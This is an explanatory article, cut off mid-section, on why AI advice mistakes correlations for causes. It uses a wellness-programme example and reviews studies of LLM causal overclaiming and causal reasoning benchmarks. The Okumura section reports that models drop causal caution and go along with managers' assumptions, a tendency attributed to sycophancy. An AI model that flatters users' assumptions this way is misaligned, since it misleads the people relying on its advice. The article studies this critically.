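# Correlation and causation in AI recommendations, and how to check them

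## What a recommendation needs from its evidence

An AI recommendation is advice from an AI system to do one thing in order to bring about another. Suppose an AI assistant advises an employer to buy a workplace wellness programme (health screenings, questionnaires and classes for staff) because employees who take part in such programmes have lower medical costs than employees who do not. This advice may be bad even if the reason is true. The lower costs among participants are a correlation (or association), meaning that taking part and having low costs occur together more often than they would by chance. An employer who buys the programme to save money is relying on a causal effect, which means that the same employees would cost less over the same period with the programme than without it.

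"Do X to get Y" is a causal claim whether or not it contains the word "cause". The epidemiologists Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, define a causal effect by comparing the outcome when someone takes an action with the outcome when they withhold it. If the two differ, the action has an effect. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If an employee joins the programme this year, we don't know what she would have cost had she not joined, and vice versa. Researchers therefore usually estimate an average effect across a population instead of the effect on one person. This is the average cost per person if everyone joined, minus the average if nobody did.

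The comparison also has to be specific. Hernán and Robins point out that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until someone specifies the alternatives, such as 150 mg a day for five years versus no aspirin. "Buy a wellness programme" is even vaguer. It could mean a yearly blood test or weekly classes, with or without cash rewards, and the alternative could be doing nothing or spending the money on something else.

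### Seeing and doing

Statisticians write P(Y|X) for the probability of an outcome Y among those who have X. They write P(Y|do(X)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for the probability of Y if someone gave X to everyone. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. The probability of rain given a low reading is high. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather, so the probability of rain given *do*(low reading) is the same as if no one had touched the needle. When the outcome is an amount, such as a medical bill, the same distinction applies to its average.

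An invented firm has 1,000 employees. The 500 with healthy habits each cost $2,000 a year in medical care, and the 500 without them each cost $6,000. The programme does not change anyone's costs, but it appeals mostly to employees who already have healthy habits.

| | Yearly cost per person | Join | Do not join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy habits | $2,000 | 400 | 100 |
| No healthy habits | $6,000 | 100 | 400 |
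| Average cost of the group | | $2,800 | $5,200 |

The 500 participants cost $1.4 million, or $2,800 each, and the 500 others cost $2.6 million, or $5,200 each. Anyone with access to the firm's records could confirm the gap of $2,400 a head. Yet the average cost would be $4,000 whether all 1,000 employees joined or none did, so the programme's causal effect is zero. An employer who took the gap for a saving would expect to save $1.2 million a year by enrolling the other 500, but would save nothing and have to pay for the programme.

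The result goes wrong because the mix of participants changes. Four in five have healthy habits when employees choose for themselves, but once the employer enrols everyone, habits no longer affect who is in the programme, and the proportion falls to one in two. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point with a garden sprinkler. Normally, the season strongly affects whether the sprinkler is on, but when a person switches it on by hand, that connection is gone, and a calculation that still relies on it will be wrong. According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the observed distribution and the distribution after an intervention can differ by any amount, and only assumptions about what causes what connect them. More records of the same kind would not help the employer, because a million employees in the same proportions would show the same $2,400.

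A correlation can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. Hernán and Robins imagine that aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but that doctors prescribe it mainly to patients at high risk of dying from heart disease. In the records, patients on aspirin then die one and a half times as often as the rest, and a doctor who withheld aspirin for that reason would be harming her patients. The same could happen with the wellness programme. Suppose it cut each participant's costs by $500, but attracted 400 of the unhealthy employees and only 100 of the healthy ones. Participants' costs would average $4,700, against $2,800 for everyone else, and the employer might well cancel a programme that was working.

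The invented firm is realistic. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) reports a trial at the University of Illinois in which participants had cost $1,384 a year less than non-participants before the programme began. The programme had no significant effect on medical spending.

### How a correlation can mislead

The problem in the invented firm is confounding. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so can produce a correlation between them. Here the confounder is healthy habits, which lead people to join and also keep their bills low. In a textbook example, firefighters may have a low risk of death because people have to be fit to become firefighters, whatever the job itself does to them. Older statisticians called such correlations "spurious", a word Hernán and Robins dislike because the association is real and only the causal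 reading of it is wrong. An insurer could still use the $2,400 gap to forecast next year's bills.

The same table could have a different explanation. The $6,000 employees might be people under treatment for serious illnesses, most of whom skip the programme because they are too unwell for it. The averages would be the same, but the illness behind the high costs would be keeping people out. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome brings about the supposed cause. Hernán and Robins treat a common version of it as a form of confounding, because an undiagnosed illness can both stop a person exercising and make her sicker later on. Checking which came first is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, since an employee may drop her exercise class in March and not get her diagnosis, and the bills, until June.

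Selection bias is distortion caused by which people or cases enter a comparison or stay in it. Suppose the firm had drawn lots for places, with 250 healthy and 250 unhealthy employees in the programme and the same numbers outside it. Both groups would average $4,000, as they should. But if half of the unhealthy participants then drop out, and the company selling the programme reports only on those who finished the year, the average for finishers is about $3,333 and the programme seems to save $667 per person. Drawing lots protects against confounding, but not against later changes in who remains in each group.

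The vocabulary can be confusing because economists and statisticians often use "selection bias" for both problems, reasoning that people select themselves into a treatment just as they select themselves into a study. When Jones and colleagues, writing as economists, report "strong patterns of selection" into the programme, they mean that healthier employees tended to join, which Hernán and Robins would call confounding.

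Chance alone can make a programme look effective. In a firm of 20 people, ten of whom join the programme, a single $50,000 operation among the non-participants raises their average cost by $5,000, which makes the programme appear to save a lot of money. Chance is the only problem on the list that a larger sample reliably fixes. Confounding and selection bias remain at any sample size.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones, misleads employers who compare participants' costs before and after a programme instead of comparing participants with non-participants. People with the highest medical bills last year probably had bad luck as well as poor health, and their luck is unlikely to be as bad again this year. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives figures for chronically ill members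 of a health plan over two years in which no programme for their conditions was running. The most expensive fifth averaged between about $20,000 and $27,000 in the first year, depending on the illness, and between about $7,000 and $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth rose from under $300 each to between $4,700 and $8,000. A wellness company that had enrolled the most expensive fifth at the start of the second year could have claimed credit for the whole fall in their costs.

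When costs follow a bell curve, the expected fall is C × σ × (1 − ρ). Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely costs vary between people; ρ is the correlation between one year's costs and the next; and C is the distance of the chosen group's average from the general average, in standard deviations. For the top fifth, C is about 1.4. Linden simulated a population with average costs of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.25, the top fifth's average costs fell by $1,417 without any intervention; with a correlation of 0.75, they fell by $472. So the weaker the correlation between years, the more a useless programme will appear to save. In real data, the change can be larger than the formula predicts. Among 118 people who received no health coaching, the 34 with the poorest physical-health scores improved by 8.28 points in three months,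 while the formula predicted 3.38. Those scores did not follow a bell curve, and medical costs generally don't either, because a few bills are enormous.

### Correlation, cause, and whether it would work here

Advice like the assistant's tends to mix up three questions: whether there is a correlation, whether it is causal, and whether the action would work here. The firm's records can show whether there is a correlation, allowing for chance. They cannot by themselves show whether it is causal because, as Hernán and Robins note, a strong association fits several explanations equally well: either thing may cause the other, something else may cause both, or the way the cases got into the data may have produced it. The absence of a correlation does not rule out a causal effect either. A programme that saved money but drew in just enough unhealthy employees would show no gap between participants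 and non-participants.

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) based a classic argument on a letter from TIAA, an insurer for college teachers. TIAA's policyholders live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but the company acknowledged in the letter that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Cartwright argued that only causal laws can distinguish associations that support an effective strategy from those that do not.

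Thirty years later, Cartwright thought her original argument had not gone far enough. *How To Do Things With Causes* (2009) argues that even a true causal law is not an especially good guide to action, because it may hold only under particular arrangements, and acting on it can upset them. Her example is California's programme to reduce class sizes. Smaller classes may well help children to read, but the state introduced them everywhere within a short time, which required far more teachers and classrooms than it had. Poor teachers and facilities offset the benefit, and reading scores did not rise as hoped.

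Even a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, leaves open whether the treatment will work elsewhere. Cartwright (2011) wrote that such a trial is ideal for showing that a treatment "works somewhere", whereas policy needs evidence that "it will work for us". *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention*, which applies a trial's result from one group of young people to another, distinguishes between generalisability, which is whether a result applies to the population the participants came from, and transportability, which is whether it applies to a different population. Differences in usual care, the people involved and how busy the staff are can all change the effect. An employer who reads about another company's wellness programme is nearly always relying on transportability. Classes that cut costs in an office with paid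 time off for exercise might not cut them in a warehouse where people work night shifts.

### Advice in words and advice as a score

The recommendation so far has been written advice from a chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text. The chatbot says that the programme "reduces" costs and that the employer "should" buy it. The causal claim is explicit, often in a single verb, so the employer can ask what evidence supports it. The verb would be the same whether that evidence was a randomised trial or a sales brochure.

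A predictive model finds patterns in past records and gives each employee a score, such as her expected medical costs next year. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly and Fazlija, 2023) describes Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Prediction from associations belongs on the lowest rung, seeing. Even when it is accurate, an ordinary score of this kind only estimates P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given observed data X. Whoever acts on the score makes a causal claim that the score itself does not contain.

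In the invented firm, a model that knew only who had joined the programme would predict costs of $2,800 for participants and $5,200 for everyone else. These predictions would be right on average, so the finance department could use them to set a budget. But if the personnel department enrolled an employee with unhealthy habits to reduce her costs, her predicted cost would drop by $2,400 while her actual cost stayed at $6,000. Using the scores to enrol the employees with the highest predicted costs has a different weakness. It assumes that the programme would help those employees most, which the model was not built to estimate. If the score also depends heavily on last year's bills, those employees' costs will tend to fall even without the programme, through regression to the mean, and the programme will appear to have worked.

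People disagree about how much of this an employer must settle before acting, and there are four main views. The first is that a correlation is often enough, because many decisions need only a good forecast or do little harm if they turn out wrong. The second is that a causal claim needs an experiment behind it, preferably a randomised trial. The third is that observational studies, which record what people did without assigning it to them, can also support causal claims if researchers design them carefully and adjust for confounders. The fourth is that no type of study is enough by itself, and the employer has to weigh the whole argument from the evidence to the prediction that this programme will work in this workplace.

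## Why AI advice treats correlations as causes

If the assistant tells the employer that a wellness programme "reduces" medical costs, and the only evidence is that participants cost less, it is making a causal overclaim, which is a statement that asserts or implies a causal effect its evidence does not support. There are three likely explanations. The research that the model learned from may make the same kind of overclaim. Because the employer asked for advice, the answer has to end in a plan and may leave out doubts about the evidence. Or the model may be unable to reason about causes well enough to detect the problem. It matters which explanation is right because the employer can change the question but not the research literature or the model.

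### Overclaiming in the sources

Researchers writing in medical journals mostly choose careful verbs and then give advice anyway. For *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, 2022), 48 reviewers read 1,170 non-randomised studies published between 2010 and 2019 in 18 leading journals of medicine, public health and epidemiology. Each study examined the link between one main exposure, such as a drug or a diet, and one main outcome. The reviewers copied out the sentence that stated this link and rated how strongly it implied a cause (not at all, weakly, moderately or strongly). They did the same for any sentence that recommended action. Two reviewers rated each study independently, and a third then decided the final rating.

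In 400 of the 1,170 studies, the abstract recommended an action. The recommendation implied causation more strongly than the finding did in 44.5% of these, about as strongly in 40.3% and less strongly in 15.3%. An abstract in the first group might report that joining a wellness programme "was associated with" lower costs, then conclude that employers should offer one. Reviewers thought that 52% of the findings across all the abstracts implied a cause moderately or strongly, compared with 76% of the recommendations.

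Two thirds of the abstracts gave no advice, so the 44.5% figure is not the share of all health studies that give unsupported advice. The reviewers also did not judge how strong the evidence was, so some of the recommendations may have been well founded. The ratings were subjective, and the two independent reviewers agreed exactly on a finding's causal strength only 35% of the time.

Part of the trouble is that "associated" no longer has a clear meaning. Of the 1,170 abstracts, 46% used "associate" as the main linking word and nine used "cause". Yet 26 of the 47 reviewers who rated individual words thought that "associate" implied at least some causation. Haber's team also rated 105 randomised trials, and "associate" was the most common linking word there too. Readers therefore can't tell from the word which kind of study it came from, and a language model that learns how people use words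 would have trouble learning the distinction from this literature.

Social science papers often use causal wording for their own findings. In August 2026, Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and three colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* on the wording of 194,631 cross-sectional studies, which are observational studies that measure everything at one point in time. Such a study might survey employees once about their habits and their medical bills, so it cannot show which came first. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, an average of 46% of the articles published between 1980 and 2024 had causal language in the title or abstract. The yearly share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60%.

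The researchers relied on software because there were too many articles to read. According to the news site Silicon Canals, they searched five databases for terms typical of cross-sectional research and removed any study that followed people over time or used a design that can support causal claims under stated assumptions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled a set of articles as causal or not, and the team checked its labels against those of human experts. They used the labels to train BERT, a smaller language model, which classified the whole collection.

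The 46% is approximate because this method makes errors in both directions. GPT-4o's causal labels were usually right, but it missed some causal wording, so the true share may be slightly higher. However, when two of the researchers read a sample of the articles from prestigious journals, only 68% met the strict definition of a cross-sectional study, and some of the rest may have had designs that justified causal wording. The errors cast less doubt on the threefold rise, since they could produce it only if the classifier had made far more of them on recent articles than on old ones.

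The problem is more common in higher-ranked journals. Silicon Canals reports that causal wording appeared in 54% of abstracts in journals above the median rank and 43% of those below it. In 2024, business research had the highest share, at 84%, followed by economics at 67%, psychology at 55%, political science at 53% and sociology at 46%. Much of the advice a model gives employers about staff programmes is likely to come from business research.

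A chatbot would still encounter this problem if it read beyond the abstract. Of the 69,580 articles for which the team had the full text, 82% contained at least one causal passage. Full texts make many more claims than abstracts, so a single causal passage is weak evidence about an article as a whole. The researchers also compared individual claims in 100 articles with the matching claims in the abstracts, and judged 27% of them to be causal overreach. Even among 25 articles whose abstracts were purely descriptive, 11 made a matching causal claim without qualification somewhere in the text.

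### Summaries that go further than the source

A model therefore has plenty of overclaims to copy. To find out whether models merely copy them, the Pennsylvania team gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 28 abstracts from leading journals that they had also shown to human readers. Silicon Canals reports that 99.3% of the model's summaries made causal claims. The researchers then removed the causal wording from the abstracts but kept the content, and 89.8% of the summaries still made causal claims. When they instead kept the original wording and added a short note that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish a cause by itself, the share fell to 41.7%. Adding feedback on the problems of interpretation as well reduced it to 30.3%.

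So the wording of the source explains rather little of what GPT-4.1 did. Removing every causal phrase made a difference of about ten percentage points, while a note about the study's design made a difference of nearly sixty. But GPT-4.1 had already learned from a vast number of other documents, and if those routinely present associations as causes, rewriting the 28 abstracts it was given would not undo that training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the literature as a whole.

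A larger test used 100 articles and five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and three from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4). The researchers varied the instructions and counted causal claims made without a hedge such as "may" or "could". Two of the four instructions made every model overclaim more than the abstracts did. One asked for plain language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, and the other asked about the research's real-world significance. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an account from the researchers' own school, also singles out requests to simplify research or explain its practical implications.

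An employer with no training in statistics would probably ask for both. A plain-language version of "participation was negatively associated with expenditure" is likely to be "the programme cuts costs", which is easier to read but makes a causal claim that the original doesn't. Giving the models the full article instead of the abstract made no detectable difference under any of the instructions.

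Asking the models for caution reduced unhedged causal claims, which appeared in an average of 5.0% of summaries across the five models. Silicon Canals reports a reduction in every model except GPT-4.1. The models could evidently write cautious summaries, and most did when asked.

The wording of such a request may matter a good deal. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten earlier models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the research warranted, such as a result from one group of patients restated as if it held for everyone. Asking the models to be accurate made this worse, according to a press release on the study, *Prominent chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings, study shows* (2025). The two results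 are compatible, because the models, the errors and the instructions all differed. The results may differ because "be accurate" does not specify which mistake to avoid, whereas a request for caution comes closer to naming it.

### When the user wants a plan

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested how a chatbot responds when a manager asks it what to do. "Causal caution" here means saying that the evidence does not establish a cause and naming other possible explanations. The study used six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI. In each one, some improvement accompanied adoption, but the evidence was too weak to show that AI had caused it. For example, one consulting firm's staff wrote reports 40% faster after the firm introduced AI, but the firm might have changed its working methods at the same time.

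Each scenario came in two versions. The academic version presented the figures, told the model to examine them in terms of causal relationships, and asked whether they showed that AI had produced the improvement. The advisory version was a manager's request for help. Okumura gave both versions of every scenario to each of four models ten times, which produced 480 answers. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models, then scored every answer from 0 to 3.

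For the wellness programme, the answer "Buy it, it lowers costs" would score 0 because it treats the correlation as a cause. Adding "but consider the decision carefully" would raise the score to 1, because it expresses a reservation without saying what the problem might be. To score 2, an answer would need to name a specific alternative explanation, such as that healthier employees may be the ones who join. To score 3, it would also have to explain what is missing, such as a comparison group chosen at random. Okumura counted scores of 2 and 3 as causal caution.

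In a second experiment, Okumura gave the models the advisory requests again and followed each answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the share of answers that showed causal caution, with 60 answers per cell.

| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Request for advice, second experiment | After the sentence asking for reconsideration |
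|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the academic answers were cautious, but few of the advice answers were until after a single sentence, when caution became common. The last column includes answers that were cautious from the start. Among those that were not, the share that became cautious after the sentence was 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 100% for GPT 5.5.

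Caution varied sharply between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 pieces of advice in the report-writing scenario were cautious, compared with one of 200 in the other five scenarios. Okumura noticed afterwards that the report-writing request was worded differently. The manager in it asks how to judge whether to adopt AI, while the other managers have more or less decided and want help with a proposal, a plan or a board presentation. The advice may have been more cautious in the report-writing scenario because the manager asked an open question instead of asking for help with a decision already made.

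However, the report-writing request was also the only one of the six that included the evidence, a 40% reduction. One of the other five, for example, explains only that a supervisor wants the whole department to use AI, and asks how to draw up the plan. Okumura describes the figures as background shared by both versions, but each answer came from a fresh session, so a model given one of those five requests did not have them and could not have been cautious about the correlation. Caution may have remained in the report-writing scenario because the question was open, or because the request included evidence to be cautious about. One scenario of that kind is not enough to tell which.

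The drop from over 90% to under 20% is therefore largely a difference between models that were told to think about causes (the academic version) and models that were not (the advisory version). The result is still useful because real managers often ask for a plan without supplying any evidence, as when an employer wants help presenting a wellness programme to the board. In five of the six scenarios, the models went along with the manager's assumption that the plan would work. They failed to question a causal claim the user had already made, which is different from mistaking a correlation for a cause.

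The experiments have other limits. Every scenario is about adopting AI and every request was in Japanese, so the drop might be larger or smaller for an English question about wellness programmes or medicines. Each request went to each model ten times, which makes the results for those requests solid, but they still cover only six scenarios. Okumura personally checked 50 of the scores, all for Claude Opus 4.7's advice, and agreed with 90%. The rest differed by no more than one point, but one point can separate an incautious answer, scored 1, from a cautious one, scored 2. The scores also measure only whether an answer mentions other explanations, so a model that names three confounders and still recommends the purchase gets full credit for caution.

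Okumura proposes that the cause is how companies train their models. People rate a chatbot's answers during training and tend to prefer those that fit what they want, so the model learns to provide them, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Narrative License*, a page by the Computational Social Science Lab in Pennsylvania, mentions that summaries can similarly change with the attitudes of the person asking. Okumura did not test this explanation. A test would have to compare versions of the same model with and without such training, and the companies do not publish enough about their methods for an outsider to do that. The drop in all four models fits the explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the models answered the question they were given, just as a human consultant hired to write a board presentation might leave out the confounders.

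The second experiment shows that the four models were able to produce the missing caution. The extra sentence mentions causal relationships but none of the specific problems, which the models supplied themselves. It is less clear that going back over an answer is what helps, because Okumura did not try a bare "please reconsider" or put the sentence into the first request, which would be simpler for the employer.

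### How well models reason about causes

Naming a possible confounder is easier than working out how it affects the numbers. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a test of whether models can do the harder task. Each of its 75 questions comes with an artificial dataset, and the researchers know the true answer because they wrote the equations that generated the data. In one dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. A model gets full marks if it identifies age as the confounder, works out the drug's effect in each age group and explains that the overall figure is misleading.

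Ten models took the test twice, once by reading the raw data and once by writing code to analyse it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 40.7% of the available marks when it read the data and 43.0% when it used code. GPT-4.1, the model that wrote causal summaries of 89.8% of the rewritten abstracts, scored 25.2% when it read the data and 37.3% when it used code. Low marks for reading the data partly reflect the difficulty of the arithmetic, since few people could spot Simpson's paradox in more than 500 rows of numbers. On questions about confounding and selection bias, using code raised GPT-4.1's score from 17.3% to 47.1%. But using code lowered the overall score of Mistral-7b, a small model whose code often failed to run, from 14.4% to 7.7%.

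The marks depended heavily on how much help the question gave. The easiest version of each question about Simpson's paradox names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest version asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome, which is how an employer who doesn't know what a confounder is will ask. Over the whole test, o4-mini's marks without code fell from 60.7% on the easiest questions to 17.8% on the hardest. Okumura also found that models did far better when the question pointed to the problem.

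Du and colleagues also found that models drew conclusions that had little to do with the data. They generated data in which an invented drink was either good or bad for people's health, and tested each version with the drink named "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so it was right twice. This is one small example with older models, but it shows how the literature and weak reasoning could reinforce each other. Models are trained on a great deal of text about sugar and health, and in this case that training outweighed the data they were given. Calling a programme "wellness" may bias models in its favour in the same way.

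GPT-4o graded the answers in CausalPitfalls. Three doctoral students in statistics regraded 150 of them, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum, which gives some confidence in the grading. The bigger problem is that every model CausalPitfalls tested is now out of date.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested newer models on a different set of problems. Each problem consists of an invented story about what influences what, a table of data that fits the story, and a question. The models work as agents, so they can write programs, run them and look at the results before answering. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields. Soil drainage, which nobody has measured, affects both whether they irrigate and how much erosion occurs. The model has to decide which variables it must leave out when estimating the effect of irrigation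 on erosion, or whether the data allow an estimate at all.

Some of the questions have no answer because the effect is not "identifiable", and the correct response is to decline. An effect is identifiable if someone who knows what influences what could work it out from enough data of the kind available. It is usually not identifiable for an employer who has records of participation and costs but not of the healthy habits that influence both. Models lose marks for declining when an answer exists, so they cannot do well by declining every question.

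Twelve models took each of two exams three times. One exam had 100 realistic tasks, and the other had 200 harder ones. The table shows how six of the models did on questions whose answers are either right or wrong, including those the models should decline to answer.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
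| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Claude Fable 5.1's lower score on the realistic exam is misleading because its provider's safety system refused some of the tasks. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues screened stories with that model and left out those that triggered a refusal.

All twelve models could work out from the story what influences what. They differed in how well they recognised whether the effect was identifiable, and the most common reasoning error on both exams was claiming that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models also tended to be too sure of their estimates. Their 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the range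 had the right centre but was too narrow.

The newest models are much better at this, but not all current models are reliable. GPT-5.5 made three attempts at each of a fixed set of 97 questions from the hard exam. It answered 91% of them correctly at least once, but only 64% correctly all three times. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 95% and 87%. Someone who asks GPT-5.5 a question once could therefore get a wrong answer even if it would answer correctly on another try.

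CausalDS is easier than real advice in one important way, because the story includes the soil and the fact that nobody measured it. No one tells a chatbot that healthy habits affect both who joins a wellness programme and what they cost, so it has to identify that itself. High marks on CausalDS show that a model can reason from a description of the causes, but not that it will produce one when an employer asks for a plan.

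### How the explanations combine

GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in both the advice experiments and CausalDS. They answered 81% and 79% of the right-or-wrong questions correctly on the realistic exam, but only 17% and 7% of their answers showed causal caution when managers asked for advice. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a lack of ability can hardly explain most of the missing caution, since one sentence was enough to bring it out in most cases. For these models, the request explains more than ability does. The older models in CausalPitfalls scored badly even when the question named the confounder, so for them poor reasoning would be enough to produce bad advice.

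The overclaiming literature, by contrast, supplies the claim itself. Suppose the employer asks a chatbot how to persuade the board to pay for a wellness programme. The model has learned from a literature in which causal wording is normal, especially in business research, so it has often seen claims like "wellness programmes reduce costs". The request takes the saving for granted, as five of Okumura's six did, and gives the model no reason to question the claim, so the model writes a fluent pitch for the board. If the employer had pasted in a study and asked for its practical significance in plain language, the Pennsylvania results suggest that the summary would have used more causal wording than the study.

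If the employer asks about causes, a recent model will probably mention that healthier employees may be more likely to join. What else it can say depends on its ability and on what it knows about the evidence. If the programme's brochure compares participants with non-participants and gives no other information about them, the best answer is that no one can work out the saving from those figures. This is the kind of answer that the models in CausalDS most often failed to give. If the brochure doesn't describe how the company made the comparison, even an excellent model can only list what might have gone wrong.

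No one has yet traced a claim from a published study, through a model's training, to a piece of advice, so the share of bad advice that each explanation accounts for is unknown. Okumura also did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. These models reason better and might raise doubts without being asked, or they might write the board presentation just as readily.

Asking for caution is the easiest remedy, but the experiments on it could not detect over-rejection, which means dismissing a causal claim that the evidence does support. The evidence was weak in all of Okumura's scenarios, and the Pennsylvania team deliberately chose studies that cannot support causal claims. A chatbot that answered every question with "healthier people may have joined" would have scored perfectly for caution in Okumura's experiment, but that answer would be wrong for the University of Illinois trial, which randomly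 selected the employees who could take part.

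## The view that a correlation is often enough

People who defend acting on correlations start with decisions that need only a forecast. An employer, for example, can budget for next year's medical bills without proof of what causes them. Defenders also argue that weak evidence about an action's effect can be enough when the action is cheap and easy to undo.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

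*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is, since carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather.

A formula makes the difference exact. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The value of doing slightly more of X is:

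dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the action's direct value, with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so calculating this term requires a forecast of Y. The second term is the value the action has because it changes the outcome, so calculating it requires a causal effect, ∂Y/∂X. The second term is zero for the umbrella because it doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for the rain dance because the dance is useful only if it brings rain.

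Setting aside money for medical bills is like carrying an umbrella, because the size of the budget doesn't affect the bills. Buying a wellness programme to reduce the bills is like doing a rain dance. The programme's only direct effect on the employer's finances is its fee, which is the same whether bills turn out high or low, so even a perfect forecast of the bills would not settle whether to buy it.

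Forecast decisions can matter a great deal. Hip and knee replacements relieve pain for years, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after surgery goes through the recovery without the benefit. Kleinberg's team took the records of 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had one of these operations in 2010. They trained a model on two thirds of the patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, about 24% did. The team estimated that giving those patients' operations to eligible people at ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

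The model can predict deaths without identifying their causes, but the proposal still relies on causal knowledge from elsewhere, namely that surgery relieves pain and does not cause the later deaths. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused some of them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from surgery, and found that those patients had not seen doctors or physiotherapists about their joints significantly more often than others.

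Even when the aim is to change the outcome, a good decision may not require an accurate estimate of the effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that a decision usually depends only on whether the effect is above or below some threshold. Suppose the wellness programme costs $600 a head and saves $1,000. An employer who attributed the whole $2,400 gap between participants and non-participants to the programme would overestimate the saving by $1,400, but would still be right to buy it. In the invented firm, where the programme saves nothing, the same mistake leads to a loss.

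For the same reason, confounded records can sometimes guide a decision better than an experiment. An experiment on 200 employees gives an unbiased estimate of the saving, but chance could easily put that estimate on the wrong side of $600. An estimate from a million confounded records hardly varies by chance, so it will lead to the right decision unless confounding moves it to the wrong side of $600. This argument is sound, but the records do not show how large the confounding is, so someone has to judge that from other evidence.

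Many companies never estimate the effects of their adverts or offers. They predict who is likely to buy or cancel, and target those people. Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this approach on data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown an advert to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. One model estimated how much the advert raised each user's chance of converting, which means responding as the advertiser wanted. The other was trained on the 15% who had not seen the advert, and predicted only who would convert without it. The second model was better at finding the users on whom the advert worked. The characteristics that predicted conversions also predicted the advert's effect, and conversions were much easier to predict.

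Predictions of this kind are a reasonable substitute for effect estimates when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the company only needs to rank people. But a company with no experimental data cannot easily check whether outcomes and effects are correlated. In Criteo's case, an experiment showed that the simpler model worked. Fernández-Loría and Provost themselves encourage companies to run experiments to evaluate their choices, including those based on non-causal models.

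### When the people at most risk are the wrong ones to target

Companies that sell subscriptions often send offers to the customers most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether these are the right customers to target. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal message, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*). Each experiment compared customers who received the offer with similar customers who did not, so Ascarza could estimate which customers it influenced.

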